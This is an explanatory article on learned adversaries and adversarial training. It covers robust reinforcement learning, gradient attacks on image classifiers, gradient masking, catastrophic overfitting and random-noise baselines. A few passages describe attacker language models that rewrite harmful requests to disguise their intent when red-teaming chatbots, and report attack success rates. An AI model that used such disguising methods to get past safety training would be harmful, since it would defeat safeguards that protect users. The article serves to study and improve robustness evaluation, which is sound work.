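# How to tell whether a learned adversary is effective: random-noise baselines, single-agent baselines and the validity of adversarial training

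## Learned adversaries and adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine-learning system more reliable by searching for inputs or situations in which it fails and then training it on them. The method grew out of work on image classifiers, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers now also use it on simulated robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In many of these cases, a second model, called a learned adversary, does the searching and is trained to get better at making the first system fail.

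Adversarial training can only be as good as the adversary's search for attacks. A system will score well against a poor adversary whether or not it is robust, so anyone who reads a claim of robustness needs a way to tell how good the adversary was.

### The basic terms

The *target* is the model or agent under attack, such as a network that reads handwritten digits or a program that controls a simulated robot. Papers also call it the victim, the protagonist or the defender. The *adversary*, or *attacker*, is the policy or search procedure that tries to make the target fail, such as a program that shoves the robot's foot as it lands. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "learned attacks"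 only for attacks that require training before use.

The *attack budget* is the set of limits on the attacker. Without limits, attacking is trivial, since anyone can make a digit unreadable by painting over it. A budget may restrict the size of a change, the number of tries or the amount of computation. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the attacker can alter each number that a simulated robot observes by at most a fixed amount, 0.075 for a one-legged hopping robot. For a chatbot, the budget might be fifty prompts per forbidden request.

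A common score is the *return*, the total reward an agent collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. If a hopping robot earns 3 points at every step and falls over after 200 steps, its return is 600. Many papers also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

When an attack can only succeed or fail, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker makes the target fail. If 65 of 100 attack prompts draw a harmful answer from a chatbot, the rate is 65 percent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "judge" for the person or program that decides which answers are harmful. They warn that "attack success rate" means different things in different studies, and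 sometimes within a single study. For example, one researcher scores a single reply to each request, while another collects many replies and scores only the one that looks most harmful.

### What attackers change

The simplest attacker makes a small change to an input. For images, the standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* both to attack networks and to train them. At each step, the method changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the target's error fastest. If the total change exceeds the change allowed by the budget, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this for a set number of steps. The attacker needs no training because it calculates the change from scratch for each image.

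An attacker has more ways to interfere with an agent that acts over time. It can, for example, change what the agent observes without changing the world. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that steers by GPS and drives into a wall because the reading is slightly off. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show how to train such an attacker. Once the target's policy is frozen, the attacker can treat the target as part of the environment, so finding the worst perturbations becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the changes to the observations, and its reward is the negative of the target's reward. The best solution is in theory the worst attack possible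 within the budget, but a neural network only approximates it, which is why the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks.

Other attackers alter the agent's actions rather than its observations, as in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024). For example, a robot's controller might command the knee to turn by a certain amount, but the joint turns by a slightly different amount.

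Often an attacker has no access to the target's sensors or motors and can influence it only through its own behavior. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this case with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3 percent of the time steps used to train the runner. The new blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in contorted positions and wins 86 percent of episodes, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time, so the attack works almost entirely through what the runner observes rather than through physical obstruction. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also influences its target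 only through its own behavior, in this case its moves in a game of Go. It gets the target to build one large group of stones with few liberties (the empty points next to a group, without which the group is removed from the board), and then captures the group.

When the target is a language model, the attacker is usually a second language model that writes prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) set out the basic method, in which one model generates test prompts, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Later versions train the attacker on the outcome. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker starts from a plain request, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it so that the intent is harder to spot.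 It also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, because the target could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

### One round of adversarial training

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a well-known early example of a learned adversary in robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues wanted policies trained in a simulator to still work where friction and weights were different. They could not list every possible difference, so they treated all of them as extra forces on the robot and let a second agent choose the forces.

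In their Hopper example, the target controls the three powered joints of a one-legged robot, and the adversary applies a force to its foot. At each time step, both agents observe the same state and act, the simulator computes the next state, and the target receives a reward $r$ while the adversary receives $-r$.

1. Hold the adversary's parameters fixed. Run a batch of episodes with both agents acting, update the target's parameters so as to raise its return, and repeat this a set number of times.
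2. Hold the target's parameters fixed. Run new episodes, and update the adversary's parameters so as to lower the target's return, again a set number of times.
3. Begin the next round from the two updated policies.

The target and adversary policies both start from random parameters, and training on Hopper took 500 iterations. Pinto and colleagues preferred a learning adversary to a fixed one because a target can overfit to a fixed adversary's actions.

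The adversaries did learn sensible tactics. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the trained adversary pushes in the cart's direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up further or let the pole fall. A push against the cart's motion might seem worse, but it would do less damage, because the target could steady the pole by slowing the cart.

The budget in this scheme is the size of the force. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. If the force is very large, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme the adversary can always stop the target from doing the task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes another problem found in later work, where the adversary can learn faster than the target and its disturbances are then too aggressive for stable training. Still, in the original results, policies from this procedure coped better with changed mass and friction than policies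 from ordinary training. With no disturbance at all, the best one for a two-legged walking robot averaged a return of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, though on Hopper the two methods performed about the same.

In symbols, the two agents are working on this problem:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;R(\mu,\nu),\qquad R(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

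Here $\mu$ is the target's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's. At step $t$, the state is $s_t$, the target's action is $a^1_t$, and the adversary's action is $a^2_t$. The target receives reward $r$, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting states and the randomness in both policies, so $R(\mu,\nu)$ is the target's expected return. The inner $\min_\nu$ gives the target's return against the most damaging adversary within the budget, and the outer $\max_\mu$ selects the target policy that makes this return as high as possible. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and at its equilibrium the order of $\min$ and $\max$ makes no difference. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same game, with discounted rewards.

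For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues write the objective the other way up, because a classifier has a loss to keep low where a robot has a return to keep high:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The classifier's parameters are $\theta$. An image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the data distribution $D$, $\delta$ is a perturbation, $S$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the *worst-case loss*. It is a property of the classifier, whether or not anyone has found the perturbation that produces it. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network.

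Training does not usually compute that inner maximum, so the target trains against an attacker that may be weaker than the best one the budget allows. Projected gradient descent stops at whatever high point it reaches. Pinto and colleagues also chose not to solve for the equilibrium at every iteration, because the computation required by the available methods grows exponentially with the number of possible actions.

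Language-model developers follow much the same alternation. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe the usual procedure as training an attacker to write adversarial prompts, training the target to resist them, and repeating. Like Liu and colleagues, they instead update both sides together, but the two groups disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. Liu and colleagues use a zero-sum game in which a single model plays both roles. They prove that the target answers every prompt safely at equilibrium, assuming that a bare refusal earns a reward of zero, but they concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Paulus and colleagues object that an attacker can win a zero-sum game by getting the target to produce gibberish, which counts as a bad answer but teaches the target little about safety. They use two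 separate models and reward the attacker for making the target treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

### Two readings of every result

A failed attack can mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak, and the failure alone does not show which. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe this problem for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. An attack can fail because its settings are badly chosen, or because something in the target obstructs the attack's calculation without removing the flaw. They note that researchers have proposed hundreds of defences and that only a handful have held up. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a claim of robustness covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has thought of.

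The 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their target was a simulated four-legged robot that earned a return of 5,851 without interference. An earlier attack, strong for its time, cut this to 284. The new learned attacker brought the return down to −1,140, with the robot travelling in the wrong direction. The robot was the same in both tests, so the return of 284 depended as much on the old attack as on the robot.

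A target may score badly under attack because it was poorly trained, rather than because the attacker is effective. A robot that has barely learned to walk will get a low return against any adversary, including one that does nothing. Andam and colleagues report returns for walking robots from several training methods, each under the most damaging attack they found. The robots trained with SA-Reg and Radial had fairly similar average returns under attack, 401 and 543, with a wide spread around both. Without an attack, the SA-Reg robot earned 6,129 and the Radial robot 3,114. The attacker took away more than nine tenths of the SA-Reg robot's return, but the Radial robot's low score is partly due to its being only about half as good to begin with.

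Well-trained agents also have bad episodes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran agents with high median returns for 100 episodes each, with no attacker and only slight random variation in the starting position, and some episodes still had very low returns. An attacker running during one of those episodes would have looked effective.

An adversary can also leave its target poorly trained. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an adversary that selects an agent's training levels to minimize the agent's return. For most of the training mixtures, around 80 percent of the levels it selected had no solution, compared with around 18 percent in an ordinary sample. The paper's hypothesis is that the agent never received reward on the selected levels and so had nothing to learn from.

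## Why training against a weak attacker proves little

When an attack on a finished system fails, the developer has to ask whether the attacker was any good. Adversarial training makes this harder to answer, because the developer keeps adjusting the system until the attack fails. Some adjustments remove a weakness, while others only stop this particular attacker from finding it.

### The argument step by step

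1. The aim of adversarial training is a low worst-case loss.
2. Any actual attacker finds a loss no higher than the worst-case loss.
3. Training lowers the loss that this attacker finds.
4. That loss can fall because the worst-case loss fell, or because the attacker now misses the most damaging attacks.

So a low loss at the end of training does not establish that the target is robust. The second premise is true by definition, provided the attacker stays within the budget. The fourth matters most, and a simple equation makes it more precise:

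$$L(\theta)=\hat{L}(\theta,f)+\text{gap}(\theta,f)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the target's parameters and $f$ for the attacker. $L$ is the worst-case loss and $\hat{L}$ is the loss that $f$ finds, both averaged over the data. The gap $L - \hat{L}$ is never negative. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call it the model's "obscurity" to the attacker. They point out that an ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary loss, but a test with an attacker can err only by making the target look better than it is.

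Usually nobody can calculate $L$ exactly, so the exact gap is unknown too, but a second attacker can give a lower bound on it. If the first attacker finds a loss of 0.1 and the second finds 0.9 on the same target, the first attacker's gap is at least 0.8.

Training lowers $\hat{L}$ and puts no pressure on the gap. Suppose that only three attacks are possible and that the attacker tries just the first two:

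| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 (never tried) | Found loss | Worst-case loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Training selects model B because its found loss is 0.1, while model A's is 0.3. Moving from A to B lowers the found loss by 0.2 but raises the worst-case loss by 0.5, so the gap between the two losses widens by 0.7. If the attacker had tried all three attacks, training would have selected A.

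This attacker always tries the same two attacks. Real attackers usually choose attacks by examining the target, most often by following its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Training the target changes those gradients, so it can change which attacks a real attacker tries.

### Gradient masking

The best-documented cases involve the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap relative of projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

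$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

If the loss changes linearly across the whole region the budget allows, FGSM finds the best perturbation available. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss further out. Developers use FGSM in training because it is fast. It needs one gradient calculation for each batch of images, while projected gradient descent with ten steps needs ten.

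Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible enough model can reach a low training loss against a single-step attack in two ways. It can become robust to every allowed perturbation, or its loss can become so curved near each image that the single step fails to find a perturbation that fools the model. They compare the second outcome to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

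They found the second outcome in an existing classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its developers had trained it on a close variant of FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues compared its error rates with those of an ordinary model of the same design:

| Attack | Error of ordinary model | Error of adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The single-step attack from training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
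| The same attack after a small random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| The most damaging attack copied from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The model performed almost as well against the attack used in its training as it did with no attack. An only slightly more sophisticated attack, with the same total budget, more than doubled the error rate. This attack uses half the budget to take a step in a random direction, which gets it away from the curved region around the image, and then calculates the gradient.

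Other measurements indicate that training had weakened the attack itself. On the ordinary model, the single-step attack reached 19 percent of the loss that a many-step attack reached, but on the adversarially trained model it reached only 7 percent. Perturbations calculated on the adversarially trained model were also less effective against a third model that had no adversarial training, which misclassified 31.1 percent of the perturbed images, compared with 39.2 percent when the perturbations came from the ordinary model. If training had only taught the model to resist a good attack, the perturbations should have remained as effective against the third model.

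Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The model still has the weakness, but its gradients no longer lead to it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the effect by computing some of the training attacks on other, fixed models, whose gradients the target model could not influence. This lowered the worst error rate under copied attacks from 40.8 to 33.4 percent. An attacker with full access to the model could still break it with the random-step attack.

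### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can set in suddenly, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network they trained with plain FGSM classified 85.18 percent of unaltered images correctly, but it classified none correctly when attacked with projected gradient descent using 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

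Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed such a network through training. For about 23 epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM was a good attack, and the loss under projected gradient descent was never more than 5 percent higher than under FGSM. Then, within an epoch, accuracy rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent under FGSM and fell from 40.1 percent to zero under projected gradient descent. A developer who tested only against FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the network had become about twice as robust.

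They also measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby, where 1 means the two point the same way and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. This agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. In a network with only four filters, they traced the problem to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the agreement from 0.08 to 0.71.

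Wong and colleagues' simple remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. The best version reached 46.06 percent accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 50.69 percent for training with a seven-step attack. They suggested that the random start works by showing the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubted this. They trained with a ten-step attack but pushed every perturbation to the extremes of the budget, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64 percent with this restriction and 50.48 percent without it. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. When they raised the budget from 8 to 10, accuracy under the strong attack was zero again, even with a random start.

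Variety may still matter when the attack has only one step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained on perturbations of size 8 and attacked it with FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at size 2 but stayed high at size 6, because the network had overfitted to particular perturbation sizes. When they varied the size during training and adapted it to the curvature of the loss, the network did not collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the network overfits to patterns in the attack much as a model with a planted backdoor responds to its trigger.

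Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training does not correct catastrophic overfitting once it starts. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then tested networks along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell by 69 to 77 percent along this line, while the training loss varied by no more than 7.5 percent and was no lower at the collapsed end.

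This failure differs slightly from the three-attack example, where training pushes toward the worse model. Pan's result is closer to a choice between model A and a model C with losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The attacker finds a loss of 0.3 on both, so training does not push the model from A to C, but it does not stop the model from drifting there either. It is unclear how this fits with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, which looks more like a push toward the worse model. Under either explanation, the training loss does not show that the model has become worse.

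Adding a few steps to an attack does not always make it strong enough to reveal a collapse. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network was 86 percent accurate against a three-step attack, even though the ten-step attack defeated it.

### Defenses that failed against stronger attacks

Gradient masking also misled researchers who tested their defenses with many-step attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers.

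One of the seven combined adversarial training with "thermometer encoding", which turns the brightness of each pixel into a string of ones and zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients do not exist. The defense's developers built a special attack for it, trained against that attack and reported an accuracy of 80 percent. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30 percent. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues, without the encoding, kept 47 percent, so the model trained against the weaker attack was less robust despite its extra defense.

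Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year with different methods. Some of their attacks use no gradients from the model. They nudge the image both ways along random directions and compare the losses to estimate which way to move. The table gives results from both groups, on different datasets and with different budgets.

| Defense | Accuracy in the weaker test | Accuracy in the stronger test | Stronger test by |
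|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| A network that removes noise from the image | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |

Uesato and colleagues also broke PixelDefend and the resizing defense, cutting their accuracy to below 10 percent and below 1 percent, respectively. Neither group broke adversarial training with projected gradient descent, which kept an accuracy of about 47 percent. This is good evidence that training against a fairly strong attacker can produce real robustness, but the figure comes from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

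Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- The attack does not reach 100 percent success even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that fool the model where the gradient attack finds none.
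- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its developers' own results. Images made to fool a different model cut its accuracy to 67 percent, while the attack with full access cut it only to 80 percent. The list of signs does not catch every case, as its authors acknowledge.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes models for reading ballot marks that often give one answer with complete confidence. Because computer arithmetic has limited precision, some of their gradients come out as exactly zero, leaving a standard attack with no gradient to follow. Similar problems have occurred outside image classification, where agents have overfit to a single adversary and later attacks have broken language-model defenses.

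### What weak attackers can still achieve

Wong and colleagues concluded that "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training," which seems to contradict the argument so far. They had good evidence from small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used an exact method that can prove whether any allowed perturbation changes a network's answer. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they proved 96.8 percent of answers safe for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7 percent for the one trained with projected gradient descent.

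More recent results on harder images support the same conclusion. Pan's repaired version of single-step training reached 50.45 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The best many-step method in the comparison reached 50.49 percent.

A weak attacker can therefore help produce a robust model. But nobody could have learned this from the training loss, which also looked fine in the runs that collapsed. The evidence came from a proof in one case and much stronger attacks in the other.

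The repairs often depend on a stronger attack as well. Wong and colleagues could save part of a failing run by testing it with a five-step attack and stopping when accuracy dropped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that plain FGSM training can recover from a collapse if it switches to projected gradient descent for a few batches when the collapse happens. Pan's method measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops by more than 8 percentage points. Even this check can miss a collapse. In one of Pan's runs without the reset, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

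Adversarial training can bring some real benefit even when gradient masking is severe. The adversarially trained ImageNet model still had an error rate of 64.8 percent under the random-step attack, but the ordinary model's was 80.0 percent. Training did make the model more robust, though by far less than it appeared to under the training attack.

Training on perturbed inputs can make a model less sensitive to small changes in general, which is why developers have long added random noise to training data. An improvement after adversarial training may therefore have little to do with the attacker's skill.

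### When the attacker is too strong

The case for training against the strongest available attacker assumes that developers care most about the worst-case loss, and in robotics they may not. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot built to follow a person at a distance of about one meter. The controllers that performed best in the real world came from ordinary training, although adversarial patterns could make them crash the robot. Controllers with guaranteed protection against such patterns drove significantly worse, and the strictness of the guarantee was the main factor in how well they drove. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports that newer training methods helped only a little, and that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed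 the gain in robustness by a factor of about ten.

A very strong attacker can also prevent learning altogether, as may have happened with the adversary that kept choosing unsolvable levels. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. In open ground, the agent can recover even when an attacker corrupts most of what it observes, but on the bridge the same corruption makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. A good agent should learn to take another route if there is one. Otherwise, the attack has to be weak enough on the bridge for the agent to get across.

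Their solution is to let the strength of the attack vary with the situation. An attack $\xi$ is "$\alpha$-reward-preserving" if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\;\geq\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{none}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each $Q$ is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then responds as well as possible. The three values are for the attack $\xi$, the worst attack in the budget and no attack. If an agent could earn 100 from $s$ onward without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with $\alpha=0.6$ the attack $\xi$ must allow it to earn at least $20+0.6\times 80=68$.

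The value of $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss under normal conditions. At $\alpha=0.6$, this ratio is 1.5. In a small grid world, an agent that planned against the full worst case avoided the path to the goal, while one with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

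The best possible responses are unknown for a neural-network agent, so Schott and colleagues use a copy of the target that lags slightly behind it. They train a second network to predict the copy's return at each attack strength. At every step, the method finds the largest strength that satisfies the condition, then draws a random strength that is usually lower.

The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and started from an agent that could already run. Agents trained at a constant attack strength did well at that strength and noticeably worse at much higher or lower ones. Agents trained at strengths drawn at random from the whole range were robust to a wider range of attacks. The reward-preserving agent with $\alpha=0.6$ earned more reward than the agents trained at random strengths, both at every strength tested and with no attack.

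These experiments cover only attacks on observations, with three training runs per setting. The main tests use the same single-step gradient attack as training, at various strengths, so a learned attacker might still find much more damaging perturbations.

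## Random noise and random opponents as the baseline for an attack

Stronger attacks exposed most of the failed defenses described above. Researchers don't always have a stronger attack, but they can test with random noise, which takes almost no compute. A *random-noise baseline* is an attacker that draws its perturbations or actions at random under the same budget as the attacker being tested.

Researchers use the baseline to test the null hypothesis that the target fails simply because something disturbs it, and that the attacker's training or optimization adds nothing. Suppose a walking robot's return drops from 5,000 to 3,000 under a trained attacker. If random noise of the same size reduces the return to 3,100, the training accounts for 100 of the 2,000 points lost. If the noise reduces it to 4,900, the training accounts for 1,900.

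*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses of image classifiers, includes a random-noise test in its checklist. For each image, the tester tries at least 10,000 random perturbations of the permitted size and checks that they succeed less often than an attack with full access to the model. The guide warns that following its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and it lists the noise test among the checks that matter only in some cases.

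Some researchers skip the noise test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which broke a defense called Sabre after fixing one line of its code, lists the noise test among several that Sabre's developers skipped. Nobody knows whether noise would have exposed the problem, but another item on the checklist would have, because in the developers' own results Sabre was more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a single-step one.

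### Matching the noise to the attack

The comparison is fair only if the noise has the same budget as the attacker. The size of the perturbation is the easiest part of the budget to match. If the attacker can change each number in an observation by at most $\varepsilon$, the noise should have the same limit, and any rule that keeps observations within a valid range should apply to both.

The timing of an attack matters when the target acts over many steps. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an agent that plays the video game Pong. One of their attackers disturbed a frame only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, about 120 times per episode. It did much more damage than an attacker that disturbed every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode. Because the counts are nearly equal, the difference must come from the timing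 of the disturbances.

Even so, the selective attacker may have had an advantage besides timing. An agent's estimate of future reward usually changes gradually, so the selected frames probably came in runs, while the other attacker's disturbances were always isolated. Kos and Song also found that an attacker who computed a perturbation every tenth frame and kept it in place until the next did as much damage as one who computed a new perturbation for every frame. Disturbances in consecutive frames may therefore do more harm than the same number of isolated ones. Testing noise in runs of the same length, starting at random moments, would separate the effect of timing from that of duration.

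The noise should also reach the target through the same channel as the learned attack. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns teams of cooperating agents, the random attack on observations picks one agent at each step and adds Gaussian noise to what it observes. The random attack on actions has a 30 percent chance at each step of forcing one agent to take a random legal action. These baselines are reasonable for an attacker that can disturb one agent at a time but would be too weak for one that can disturb the whole team.

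Even after careful matching, an attacker that knows the target's weights has information that noise does not use, so it may outperform noise as much because of that information as because of any skill in using it.

### Uniform, Gaussian and sign noise

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most earlier work used only uniform and Gaussian noise. Uniform noise draws each value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with equal probability. Gaussian noise draws each value from a bell curve and clips it to the same range. The paper adds random-sign noise, in which each value is either $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$ with equal probability.

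The choice matters because many independent random values partly cancel when added together, and the typical size of their sum is proportional to the root-mean-square size of each value.

| Noise | Root-mean-square size of each value |
|---|---|
| Uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | $0.58\,\varepsilon$ |
| Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, cut back to the limit | $0.72\,\varepsilon$ |
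| Random sign | $\varepsilon$ |

Random-sign noise is stronger because it uses the whole budget on every coordinate. Many gradient attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, do this too, so comparing them with uniform noise gives them an advantage of about 1.7 times that has nothing to do with gradients. Random signs lose their advantage over other noise if the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, because the researcher can then scale any random vector up to the limit.

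Other kinds of noise can do more damage than random signs, even under a per-coordinate limit. Andam and colleagues also tried exponential noise, whose values are all positive, and noise that drifts over time toward $+\varepsilon$ on every coordinate. Both tend to push all the coordinates up together. If a target adds up 100 inputs with the same positive weight $w$, exponential noise shifts the total by more than $20\,\varepsilon w$ on average, although the noise on each input averages only about a fifth of the limit. Random signs typically shift the total by $10\,\varepsilon w$, because the positive and negative shifts mostly cancel.

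Researchers seldom know in advance which kind of noise will hurt a given target most, so Andam and colleagues ran all five kinds and, for each value of $\varepsilon$, reported the one that left the target with the lowest return. Picking the lowest of five measurements makes noise look slightly more damaging than it is, but this error is acceptable in a test of the attacker because it makes the baseline harder to beat.

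### How far an attack should outperform noise

Consider a target that computes a score from $d$ inputs and fails if the score falls too low:

$$s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d$$

Suppose all the weights have the same size $w$, though some may be negative, and the attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. Each input contributes $\varepsilon w$, so the total shift is

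$$\text{worst-case shift}=\varepsilon\,d\,w.$$

Random signs also change each input's contribution by $\varepsilon w$, but up or down with equal probability. The average shift is zero, so in about half of all draws the noise helps the target. The variances of the $d$ contributions add up to $d\,\varepsilon^2w^2$, which gives

$$\text{standard deviation of the random shift}=\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d}\,w.$$

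The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{d}$. A simulated Hopper robot observes 11 numbers, so the ratio is about 3.3. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32$ pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the ratio is about 55.

The number of inputs also determines how well noise does when it gets many tries. With 11 inputs there are only $2^{11}=2{,}048$ patterns of signs, and one of them is the exact worst case. The chance that 1,000 random draws include it is

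$$1-\left(\tfrac{2047}{2048}\right)^{1000}\approx 39\%.$$

There is a 99.7 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 draws gets ten or more of the 11 signs right, which produces at least 82 percent of the worst-case shift. With 3,072 inputs, the best of 1,000 draws typically produces about 6 percent of the worst-case shift. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many tries each side gets.

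By the same arithmetic, an attacker facing a target with 11 inputs must get at least nine of the signs right to produce a shift twice as large as the standard deviation under random signs. With 3,072 inputs, it needs to get only about 52 percent of them right, and its shift is then less than 4 percent of the worst case. A clear win over single random draws is therefore good evidence of a capable attacker when the target has few inputs, but a very poor attacker can win just as clearly when the target has thousands.

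Assuming equal weights gives the largest possible ratio. In general, the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$ and the standard deviation under random signs is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. If only one input has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1, and a random sign is the best attack half the time. An image classifier that relied equally on 11 of its 3,072 inputs and ignored the rest would have a ratio of 3.3.

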